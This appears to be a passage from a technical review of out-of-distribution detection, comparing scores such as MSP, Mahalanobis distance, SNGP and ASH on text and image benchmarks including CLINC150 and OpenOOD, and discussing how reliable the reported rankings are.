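When known and OOD texts come from unrelated corpora, a detector can tell them apart without representing the known classes at all. Such corpora differ in vocabulary, length, punctuation and format, and any one of these can be enough to separate them. An IMDB review, for example, is more than 20 times as long as an SST-2 sentence. Given OOD examples, Arora and colleagues' word-count classifier reached at least 96.7% on all 12 background shifts. Uppaal and colleagues' untuned network separated newsgroup posts from other corpora but could not tell one newsgroup from another.

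Held-out headlines come from the same publisher as the known ones and have the same style and length, so the detector has to rely on topic. The topics also overlap. Baran and colleagues merged similar News Category classes because they were so easily confused, and the word-count classifier reached only 72% on the news pair even though it was trained with OOD examples. MSP did better, so 72% is not an upper limit. But a hypothetical headline about a senator's divorce might fit either politics or family life. If one of those classes is known and the other held out, no score can correctly separate every such headline, so an AUROC of 100% may be impossible on this test.

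CLINC150 falls between the two extremes. Its out-of-scope requests are written in the same style as the in-scope ones, yet detectors reach 97% or 98%. One likely reason is that its intents are narrow. Requests for a bank transfer are much alike, while a news class such as politics covers thousands of different events. In Podolskiy and colleagues' fine-tuned RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between a CLINC150 request and the centre of its class was 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. Because the classes are so compact, even an out-of-scope request close to one of them tends to fall outside it.

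How far these results apply to a real system therefore depends on what its users send. A bank's assistant with narrow intents is similar to the CLINC150 test, while a system that sorts articles into broad subjects is closer to the News Category test. Near-perfect results on SNLI or IMDB don't predict how well the article-sorting system will handle a new subject.

### Large language models and the meaning of "unseen"

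The difficulty remains with larger models. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (*How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, as a classifier. This model is small by late-2026 standards, but it has more than 70 times as many parameters as the RoBERTa used in most of the earlier tests.

In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on CLINC150, MSP reached an AUROC of 91% to 93%, depending on how they read out the text's features. ASH, which switches off many of the activations, had the highest AUROC, 93.7%. Zhou and colleagues' method, which trains the model on artificial outliers placed just beyond the edges of the known classes, reached an AUROC of 93.6% and the lowest FPR95, 21.6%. Five years earlier, Podolskiy and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 98.4% and an FPR95 of 7.3% using RoBERTa and Mahalanobis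 distance. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the comparison doesn't show that large models are worse at out-of-distribution detection, but size alone evidently brings no large gain.

With IMDB as the ID set and Yelp as the OOD set, MSP on the same model had an AUROC of 41% to 46%, below chance. The model was generally more confident about Yelp reviews than about the film reviews it had trained on. This would be expected if what it learned about sentiment also applies to Yelp reviews and they are somewhat easier to classify. Zhou and colleagues' method raised the AUROC to 67.0%, which is an improvement only if the operator wants Yelp reviews rejected.

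*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) detects unfamiliar inputs to models that summarise or translate, which have no classes and therefore no MSP over classes. The usual approach averages the vectors of all tokens in a text and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Averaging can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. Suppose that every familiar text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has one at (−1, 1) and one at (1, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so no distance between averages can distinguish the texts.

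AP-OOD replaces the plain average with weighted ones. Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions w₁, w₂ and so on:

distance = (w₁·z̄ − w₁·μ)² + (w₂·z̄ − w₂·μ)² + …

Here z̄ is the average token vector of the text, and μ is the average over the training data. AP-OOD learns the directions and computes a separate average for each, giving more weight to the tokens that point most strongly along it. If all tokens get equal weight and there are as many directions as features, the formula reduces to the ordinary distance.

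Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model trained to summarise BBC news. Across four OOD sets, the average FPR95 was 39.7% for Mahalanobis distance, 27.8% for the best earlier method and 4.7% for AP-OOD. The largest gain was on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where AP-OOD had an FPR95 of 12.9%, against 74.2% for the best earlier method. An operator may well want to catch this background shift. Hofmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". On translation the gain was small, with an average FPR95 of 70.4% for AP-OOD and 77.1% for the best earlier method.

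Large language models are pretrained on so much text that it can also be unclear which inputs count as unseen. Uppaal and colleagues define ID data by the task's labelled dataset, regardless of what was in the pretraining data. CLINC150 still makes sense under that definition, because an input counts as unseen if none of the task's labels covers it. An assistant with no intent for sports results should decline a question about them even if its language model was pretrained on a lot of text about sport.

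The definition does not work for a general-purpose model without such a list. Hofmann and colleagues point out that the training data for such a model are often secret and so broad that OOD examples are hard to find, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution counts as ID. Tests on classifiers have a practical problem too, because the test corpora are public and most are older than current models, so pretraining may have included the test texts, and perhaps their labels. A text can then be OOD for the classifier even though the underlying network was trained on that exact text.

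A language model can also answer "none of these" directly, without a score or threshold. *Agentic Clustering* uses a team of language-model agents to sort texts into categories. It keeps the 1,000 out-of-scope test requests in CLINC150 and counts "none" as their correct category, which makes the test closer to an assistant's actual task. But a single answer per request gives only one rate of missed OOD inputs and one rate of false alarms, so AUROC and FPR95 can't be computed unless the model also supplies a graded confidence.

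## Single-pass uncertainty methods against ensembles

Post-hoc scores can use only the features the classifier has already learned. Other methods change the network before or during training so that one forward pass gives a more useful measure of uncertainty. Researchers usually compare these methods with ensembles and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which both require more computation. MC dropout passes each input through one network several times, randomly switching off some activations each time, and averages the results.

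The most extensively tested single-pass method here is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), Liu, Padhy and colleagues repeated the main tests with some changes, and the ensemble did better the second time.

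### How SNGP works

A classifier only has to keep the information that separates its classes. It may therefore give very different inputs nearly the same features, which researchers call feature collapse. If a network distinguishes trucks from frogs mainly by whether they have wheels, a wheelbarrow may have the same features as a truck, and no score computed from those features could then detect it. SNGP constrains the hidden layers to prevent this and replaces the output layer with one that responds to distance from the training data.

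Many modern networks consist largely of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input: h(x) = x + g(x). Suppose that, for any two inputs, the corrections differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, with α below 1. The distance between the outputs then stays within fixed limits:

(1 − α) ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α) ‖x − x′‖

The lower limit prevents different inputs from collapsing to the same output, and the upper limit prevents small changes to the input from having large effects. These limits multiply from block to block. After 12 blocks with α = 0.1, a distance can shrink to 28% of its original size or grow to about three times that size. With α = 0.5, it can shrink to 1/4,096 or grow 130-fold, so the limits barely constrain distances unless α is small.

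Spectral normalisation limits α. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. SNGP estimates this norm after every training update and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a bound c. The guarantee requires c to be below 1, but Liu and colleagues set it to 6 for their image network because tighter bounds on convolutional layers reduced accuracy. They applied the step to only one layer of the language model BERT, reasoning that pretraining already preserves distances well. The proof therefore covers neither network, and only tests can show whether the step helps.

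The second change concerns the output layer. With an ordinary output layer, confidence grows with distance from the boundary between classes, even where there are no training data. A Gaussian process instead compares the input with the training examples, using a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as their features move apart:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖h(x) − h(x′)‖² / 2)

When an input is far from all the training examples, its similarity to each is close to 0. The expected logits are then close to 0 and their variance is close to its maximum, so the predicted probabilities are nearly equal across classes.

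An exact Gaussian process for CIFAR-10 would have to invert a matrix with 50,000 rows and columns. SNGP approximates it with D random features, 1,024 in the image tests:

φ(x) = √(2/D) cos(A h(x) + b)

The entries of A and b are random and stay fixed. The logit of class k is φ(x)·βₖ, and ordinary training adjusts βₖ together with the hidden layers. In the last pass through the training data, SNGP also builds a matrix Σₖ for each class, which gives the variance of that class's logit:

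Σₖ⁻¹ = I + sum over training inputs of pₖ(1 − pₖ) φφᵀ

vₖ(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σₖ φ(x)

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k for the training input. Each training input reduces the variance for new inputs with similar features.

A high variance should make the prediction less confident. The 2022 version divides the logits by √(1 + (π/8)v(x)) before the softmax. For two classes with logits of 4 and 0, raising the variance from 0 to 10 lowers the top probability from 0.98 to 0.86. The 2020 version draws ten random sets of logits and averages their softmax outputs, without further passes through the network.

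For detection, the 2020 version computes an uncertainty from the n logits:

u(x) = n / (n + exp f₁(x) + … + exp fₙ(x))

A higher u means a less familiar input, so the score is S(x) = −u(x). If all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network are 0, u is 0.5. If one of them is 8 and the rest are 0, u is 0.003. S and the energy score rank inputs identically when computed from the same logits. SNGP changes the logits themselves, because its Gaussian-process layer should pull them towards zero for inputs far from the training data.

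Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for measuring distance. Suppose that the labels of inputs outside the training domain could be anything, and that the aim is to minimise the worst possible loss. The best prediction is then a weighted mix:

P(familiar) × the classifier's prediction + P(unfamiliar) × equal probabilities for all classes

This shows that a classifier needs some estimate of P(familiar), but it doesn't show that distance in feature space provides a good one. The worst-case assumption is also too pessimistic for many inputs. In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues give the example of pickup trucks in CIFAR-100, for which a CIFAR-10 classifier can sensibly favour "truck".

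### DUQ and DDU

Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) in 2020. It learns a centre for each class in feature space and uses the distance to the nearest centre as its uncertainty. To prevent collapse, it adds a penalty to the training loss:

strength × (‖gradient of the network with respect to its input‖ − 1)²

The gradient penalty discourages the output from changing much faster or much more slowly than the input. It works with any architecture, while spectral normalisation needs residual blocks. But it roughly doubles the computation of each backward pass in training, according to *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021). Liu and colleagues object in the 2020 SNGP paper that a gradient of exactly 1 can push the correction g(x) in a residual block towards zero, so that the block returns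 its input unchanged.

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies spectral normalisation but keeps the ordinary softmax layer for predicting labels. After training, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and uses the log density of a new input's features as the score. This is close to computing a Mahalanobis score on a spectrally normalised network.

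### The SNGP trials

For the image tests, Liu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The OOD sets were SVHN and the other CIFAR set. They trained each method with ten random seeds, and used ten networks for the ensemble and ten passes for MC dropout. Besides detection, they measured calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. These are the results from 2020:

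| ID set | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, other CIFAR set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain network | 96.0% | 2.3% | 78.1% | 83.5% | 3.9 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 96.0% | 2.1% | 97.1% | 83.2% | 27.1 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble | 96.6% | 1.0% | 96.4% | 88.8% | 38.1 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.9% | 1.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 6.3 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | Plain network | 79.8% | 8.5% | 88.2% | 74.5% | 5.2 ms |
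| CIFAR-100 | MC dropout | 79.6% | 5.0% | 83.2% | 75.7% | 46.8 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 80.2% | 2.1% | 88.8% | 78.0% | 42.1 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 79.9% | 2.5% | 92.3% | 80.1% | 6.9 ms |

SNGP detected out-of-distribution inputs best in all four tests and took about a sixth of the ensemble's time. DUQ detected them better than the plain network on CIFAR-10 but slightly worse on CIFAR-100, and it was less accurate on both.

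The plain network's 78.1% on SVHN is suspiciously low. SVHN has 2.6 times as many test images as CIFAR-10, so random scores would reach 72% if OOD images were the positive class, as the description suggests. In the 2022 version, a plain network of the same design separated the two sets with an AUROC of 94.6%.

That version reports AUROC instead of AUPR and uses MSP as the score for every method. It also makes it possible to see what each half of SNGP contributes:

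| Method | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against SVHN | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.6% | 89.3% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| MC dropout | 93.4% | 90.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Ensemble | 94.7% | 91.4% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 94.5% | 89.4% | 79.8% | 79.3% |
| Gaussian-process layer only | 96.4% | 90.2% | 83.5% | 79.7% |
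| SNGP | 96.0% | 90.2% | 84.6% | 79.8% |

SNGP still beats the ensemble on house numbers, which are far-OOD, but the ensemble now wins on both near-OOD tests. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, SNGP is only 0.3 points better than a plain network.

Several things changed between the versions, including the score and the ensemble's performance, so the reversal has no single clear cause. With the 2020 score, SNGP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 98.4% instead of 96.0%, a difference larger than SNGP's lead over the ensemble in the table. The ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.4 points above the plain network's in 2020 and 2.1 points above it in 2022.

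The effect of spectral normalisation also differs between the two versions. In the 2020 version, adding it to a CIFAR-100 network with a Gaussian-process layer raised AUPR by about five points on both OOD sets. In the 2022 version, it raised AUROC by 1.1 points on SVHN and almost nothing on CIFAR-10, and it did not improve results with a CIFAR-10 classifier. Most of SNGP's benefit on these images therefore seems to come from the output layer, which is easier to add to an existing training recipe than spectral normalisation.

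Data augmentation can help as much as either half of SNGP. Liu and colleagues trained a plain network with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each training image. The network reached an AUROC of 92.3% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, above both SNGP (90.2%) and the ensemble (91.4%), with no extra computation at test time. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it matched SNGP at 79.8%. Adding AugMix to SNGP also raised its AUROC on CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 84.6% to 87.0%.

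An operator who can run several networks could use an ensemble of SNGP networks, which had the best near-OOD results without AugMix on CIFAR-10 (92.0%) and the best overall on CIFAR-100 (81.9%). It beat an ordinary ensemble by about half a point, while ensembling itself adds one or two points.

### What retraining controls

Post-hoc scores can all be tested on one trained network, but the SNGP trials train new networks for every method. Using ten seeds makes it possible to measure how much the results vary between training runs, which a test on one network cannot do.

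For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, the reported spread is about two points of AUROC. If this is a standard deviation and the results are roughly normal, a single plain network would beat a single SNGP network about one time in 20. A network with only the Gaussian-process layer would beat SNGP about one time in three, so a small lead in a single-run test is weak evidence that one method is better.

Retraining changes the features, the logits and sometimes the training schedule together. In 2020, Liu and colleagues trained SNGP for longer and at a lower learning rate than the standard recipe for this network. Their main results also lack a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score on the plain network, so they do not show whether retraining works better than switching to a stronger post-hoc score.

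### Confidence on corrupted images

Postels and colleagues compared the methods on a different task, which was to assign lower uncertainty to correctly classified images than to misclassified ones. They trained ResNet-50 networks on the CIFAR sets, five times per method, and corrupted the test images with noise, blur and similar damage. AUROC here is the chance that a random correct prediction has lower uncertainty than a random wrong one, so these figures do not measure how well the methods detect new classes. The last two columns come from networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The Cityscapes images are real photographs with artificial damage, and the CARLA images come from simulated drives in changing light and rain.

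| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2% | 76.2% | 81.5% | 85.4% |
| MC dropout | 86.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Ensemble | 85.0% | 82.4% | 83.5% | 86.3% |
| SNGP | 83.3% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 85.3% |
| DDU | 67.3% | 63.5% | 73.1% | 46.7% |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats the entropy of a plain network, although it falls just short on CARLA. The ensemble outperformed SNGP in every column of their results table. DUQ reached 77.3% on CIFAR-10 and failed to train on CIFAR-100, where its class centres became too noisy.

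DDU's score measures feature density, which helps explain its poor results. An image halfway between two known classes can have ordinary features and still be easy to misclassify. Feature density ignores that ambiguity, which is a fault for predicting errors but an advantage for detecting new classes. Postels and colleagues do describe the single-pass methods as competitive at OOD detection. A system that needs to both predict errors and detect new classes may need two scores.

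They also varied how strictly each method preserves distances. For SNGP, DUQ and DDU, they found no strong link between this strictness and either detection or the quality of the confidence estimates. They suspect that ordinary distance is a poor measure of how similar two high-dimensional inputs are. For example, a slight movement of the camera can change most of the pixels without changing what a photograph shows. The lack of a strong link is consistent with the small effect of spectral normalisation in the 2022 SNGP results.

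### Larger data and pretrained networks

On ImageNet, the 2022 SNGP paper reports only accuracy and calibration. With a ResNet-50, SNGP was about as accurate as the plain network (76.1% against 76.2%) and reduced calibration error from 3.2% to 1.3%. The ensemble was more accurate, at 77.9%, with a calibration error of 1.7%. These results show that SNGP scales to 1,000 classes, but not whether it keeps its advantage in detection at that scale.

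*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested detection at this scale by further training a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each of 18 methods, using five seeds. The OOD data were mildly corrupted ImageNet photographs, which is a covariate shift, so the results apply only to the broad meaning of OOD. DDU came last with an AUROC of 67.5%. The paper left out DUQ because of memory and stability problems. The Mahalanobis score came first, but the researchers had tuned it on the same corruptions at the same severity, and its lead vanished at the next severity level.

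A shallow ensemble did best among the methods that produce a range of predictions for each input, which include SNGP, MC dropout and the full ensemble. It is one network with several output layers, so it needs only one pass through the hidden layers. Mucsányi and colleagues scored each method's predictions in up to 14 ways and reported the best result, which may inflate the results of methods with more scoring options.

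They also tested the usual explanation of why ensembles should detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose two networks give (1, 0) and (0, 1) for one input, and both give (0.5, 0.5) for another. The average prediction is the same, but the networks disagree about the first input and agree that the second is ambiguous. The uncertainty splits accordingly:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

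The two terms are 0 and 0.69 for the first input, and 0.69 and 0 for the second. On ImageNet, however, they rose and fell together, with rank correlations of at least 0.78 for all 12 methods. When Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement as the shallow ensemble's score, its detection performance fell to the level of a plain network, although high disagreement should in theory indicate unfamiliarity.

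The methods ranked very differently when all the experiments were repeated on CIFAR-10. On nine of 13 tasks, the rank correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 was 0.5 or less. SNGP's wins on CIFAR are therefore weak evidence about how it would do on ImageNet.

The evidence on pretrained networks is more favourable, but it comes mainly from one language model and one dataset. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the CLINC150 intents and tested it on the out-of-scope requests, again with ten seeds. Where both versions of the paper report detection figures, the figures match. The timings come from the 2020 version.

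| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | AUPR | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.5% | 2.4% | 89.7% | 75.7% | 10.4 ms |
| MC dropout | 96.1% | 2.1% | 93.8% | 79.9% | 85.6 ms |
| Ensemble | 97.5% | 1.3% | 96.4% | 86.2% | 84.5 ms |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 1.4% | 96.9% | 88.0% | 17.4 ms |

SNGP's AUROC lead over the ensemble is smaller than the reported spread of one point, but SNGP took about a fifth as long. It still took 67% longer than the plain network. Some of that overhead may be avoidable, because a network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary output layer took just as long as SNGP. The normalisation only changes the stored weights, so a trained network should not need to repeat it for each request.

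The plain network in this table is a weak baseline for post-hoc detection. Podolskiy and colleagues got 97.3% using Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, so someone who already has such a classifier can probably match SNGP's detection here without retraining it.

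## Standardised re-runs of many scores

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the papers use different networks, test images and tuning. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in more than 100 papers on OOD detection and open-set recognition and found no consistent pattern. Their solution is OpenOOD, a code library in which one team implements many researchers' methods and runs them all under the same rules.

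With this design, an inventor can no longer pick favourable tests or set up rival scores badly. But the OpenOOD team knows most methods less well than their inventors do, so a bad result may come from a bad implementation. The team also isn't fully neutral, since it includes inventors of ReAct, ViM and the nearest-neighbour score. It shows no obvious favouritism, though, as each of these three loses to MSP on some tests.

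### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

The current version has four standard benchmarks, each named after its in-distribution dataset. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that takes less compute to train on.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets | Outliers for training | Outliers for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 Tiny ImageNet classes |
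| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | As for CIFAR-10 | As for CIFAR-10 | As for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | As for ImageNet-200 | None | As for ImageNet-200 |

Zhang and colleagues removed images that overlap with the known classes, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 for the CIFAR-10 benchmark. They also left out the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet sets, which contain telltale artefacts. Later audits found that SSB-hard still contains some images of ImageNet classes.

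The protocol requires that the outliers for training, tuning and testing have no classes in common. To get training outliers for the CIFAR benchmarks, the team took the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and dropped 203 that are related to CIFAR classes. They provide no training outliers for ImageNet-1K because they found it too hard to avoid overlap with the test sets.

For scores with adjustable settings, the library tries several values and keeps the one with the best AUROC on the tuning outliers and some held-out ID images. This avoids the separate tuning for each test set used in the original ODIN experiments. But the tuning outliers come from the same collections as one of the test sets, Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O. Most operators would not have samples this similar to the inputs they will face.

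The results on the three smaller benchmarks are averages over three training runs of a ResNet-18. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single pretrained ResNet-50, so they don't include variation between training runs.

### No score wins everywhere

These are the AUROCs of eight post-hoc scores, with near-OOD before far-OOD:

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
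| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% / 88.0% | 79.9% / 79.3% | 80.3% / 91.7% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% / 89.7% | 58.7% / 69.4% | 61.9% / 74.7% | 55.4% / 74.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% / 92.2% | 80.2% / 82.9% | 82.6% / 88.1% | 77.0% / 86.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| ViM | 88.7% / 93.5% | 75.0% / 81.7% | 78.7% / 91.3% | 72.1% / 92.7% |
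| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| ASH | 75.3% / 78.5% | 78.2% / 80.6% | 82.4% / 93.9% | 78.2% / 95.7% |

A different score has the best near-OOD result in each column. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest, is best on ImageNet-1K but almost 13 points worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, MSP with rescaled logits reaches 83.7% and is the only post-hoc score that beats unscaled MSP on near-OOD data.

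Plain Mahalanobis distance scores below MSP in all eight comparisons. The multi-layer version does even worse, with a near-OOD AUROC of 46.3% on CIFAR-100, below chance. Lee and colleagues had found the opposite, but they tuned on images from each test set and used the resized sets. Relative Mahalanobis distance largely fixes the problem and is never more than a point below MSP on near-OOD data.

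ODIN does worse than MSP on all four near-OOD tests but does better on three of the four far-OOD tests. The energy score is within a point of MSP on every near-OOD test, so its advantage is also limited to far-OOD data.

Progress has generally been slower on near-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, ASH beats MSP by 2.2 points on near-OOD data and 10.5 on far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers designed and tested earlier methods mainly on far-OOD sets. The way the team sorted the ImageNet sets may exaggerate the contrast, because they were more likely to class a set as near-OOD if new scores had made little progress on it. But the same pattern appears on CIFAR-100, where the team sorted the test sets by content. The largest gains over MSP in the table for CIFAR-100 are 0.6 points on near-OOD data and 5.2 on far-OOD data.

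Retraining helps mainly on small images. LogitNorm, which trains a network on logit vectors of a fixed length, reaches 92.3% on near-OOD data and 96.7% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, better than any post-hoc score. On ImageNet-1K, however, its near-OOD result of 74.6% is worse than MSP's. *RankOOD* (2025) also reports mixed results for G-ODIN, a variant of ODIN that requires retraining. G-ODIN does best on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100 but worst on near-OOD data for every ID dataset tested.

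Outlier exposure has the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, at 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD sets. The outliers and Tiny ImageNet share no classes, but both come from ImageNet. On far-OOD data, outlier exposure reaches 81.4%, less than relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses no training outliers.

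MOS also does much worse here than in the original paper's tests. Its AUROCs on ImageNet-1K are 72.9% and 82.8%, both below those of MSP. Its classifier was about three points less accurate than the standard one, so this may not have been a fair test of MOS.

The ImageNet-1K ranking applies to one kind of network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that, with a Swin Transformer, the average AUROC is 45.4% for ASH and 82.5% for MSP. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examines another variable, the training recipe, using 56 versions of ResNet-50.

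### The first version gave different answers

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares 35 methods on nine benchmarks: four for OOD detection, four for open-set recognition and one for anomaly detection. It reports only one run of each method, which it lists as a weakness. Version 1.5 added repeated runs and replaced the open-set and anomaly benchmarks with ImageNet-200 and two full-spectrum tests. It also changed the test sets for ImageNet-1K and the outliers used for training.

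Some of the AUROCs changed a great deal:

| Method and test | First version | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, ImageNet-1K near-OOD | 69.3% | 76.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, ImageNet-1K near-OOD | 80.8% | 71.1% |
| MSP, ImageNet-1K far-OOD | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis, ImageNet-1K far-OOD | 94.0% | 74.3% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 near-OOD | 66.5% | 84.2% |
| Outlier exposure, CIFAR-100 near-OOD | 63.7% | 88.3% |

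On ImageNet-1K near-OOD data, nearest neighbours went from 11.5 points ahead of MSP in the first version to almost five points behind in version 1.5. The first version's near-OOD group consisted of Species, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O. Version 1.5 moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O to the far-OOD group and dropped Species and ImageNet-O. ImageNet-O was designed to be especially hard for MSP. The old far-OOD group included two digit datasets, on which Mahalanobis distance may have done well.

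Neither selection is clearly right. The first version's group would be more informative for a wildlife app, where near-OOD plants and animals matter. A common protocol makes results comparable, but the ranking still depends on which test sets its designers chose.

The results for outlier exposure depended on the training outliers. The first version used the whole Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes some CIFAR classes, so the network was probably learning to be unsure about some classes it was supposed to recognise. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the standard network. Yang and colleagues concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary, but with cleaner outliers the same method had the best near-OOD result.

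The change for Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 is harder to explain because both versions used almost the same test images. The difference of nearly 18 points is also far larger than the standard deviation across training runs, which is 2.4 points in version 1.5. Zhang and colleagues mention fixing bugs in the code but do not say whether any of them affected this score. If a shared implementation contains an error, it affects everyone who copies the results.

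### Data augmentation and running time

Training on altered copies of images can improve detection, although these techniques were developed for other purposes. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 76.0% to 77.5% and ASH's from 78.2% to 82.2%, the highest in the v1.5 paper. All six augmentation methods improved ASH on this test, some only slightly.

The gains are less reliable elsewhere. On ImageNet-200, only AugMix improved ASH's near-OOD result, while RegMixup, which blends pairs of images, lowered it from 82.4% to 79.4%. But RegMixup gave MSP its best result on the same test, 84.1%, so an operator has to test the augmentation and the score together.

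Running times also depend on the implementation. Zhang and colleagues list ASH among the methods that can multiply the time a prediction takes. But in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a score on top of ASH that takes about as long as an ordinary forward pass. They also timed the preparation that some methods need before scoring, and found that ViM takes a long time to prepare, while relative Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours are slow both to prepare and to use.

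### Altered images of known classes

The full-spectrum benchmarks keep the same OOD images but add altered images of known classes to the ID test set. A detector should accept these too. They come from three sets:

- ImageNet-C has photographs with noise, blur and other damage. OpenOOD samples 10,000 of them across 15 kinds of damage and five levels of severity.
- ImageNet-R has 30,000 images in other styles, such as drawings and sculptures.
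- ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 new photographs that its creators collected in much the same way as the original test set.

On ImageNet-1K, the near-OOD AUROC of most methods falls by more than 10 points. MSP falls from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS has the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. The best result, 69.7%, comes from training with AugMix and using SHE, a score that compares an input's features with a stored template for each class.

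These averages conceal how badly MSP handles the altered images. Because AUROC is a share of correctly ranked pairs, the full-spectrum figure is a weighted average:

full-spectrum AUROC = w × (AUROC with ordinary ID images) + (1 − w) × (AUROC with altered ID images)

Here w, the share of ordinary images in the ID test set, is 45,000 out of 95,000, or 0.47. Solving for the last term gives an AUROC of about 47%, so MSP ranks an altered image of a known class below a near-OOD image slightly more often than above it.

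Zhang and colleagues consider this a serious fault, because a classifier that can label blurred dogs is less useful if the detector rejects them. The argument is weaker for images that the classifier gets wrong. Its accuracy is 76.2% on the ordinary images and 54.4% on the enlarged set, which implies about 35% on the altered images alone. An operator might well prefer to reject the 65% that it mislabels, but a low score for any of them reduces the full-spectrum AUROC.

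### How much of a ranking is chance

Three training runs give a rough idea of how much results vary by chance. On CIFAR-10 near-OOD data, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.25 points for MSP and 1.85 points for ODIN. FPR95 varies much more. For MSP on the same test, *AOE* (2026) lists 48.2% with a spread of 3.9 points. An FPR95 difference of two or three points between separately trained networks may therefore mean little.

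Results can also depend on which classes are unknown, and repeating the training doesn't measure this. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied this effect in open-set tests, which usually average over three to five splits of a dataset's classes. They ran 1,000 tests for each of five methods on each dataset, varying both the split and the training run. From these, they drew five results per method at random, noted which method had the highest average, and repeated this 10,000 times.

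ODIN usually won most often, but temperature scaling and OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" class after training, also had a substantial chance of winning. On Tiny ImageNet, measured by AUPR with OOD as the positive class, each of the five methods won more than 15% of the time. Five or fewer tests were enough to find a statistically significant difference in AUROC in only six comparisons between two methods, and in some comparisons even 1,000 tests were not enough.

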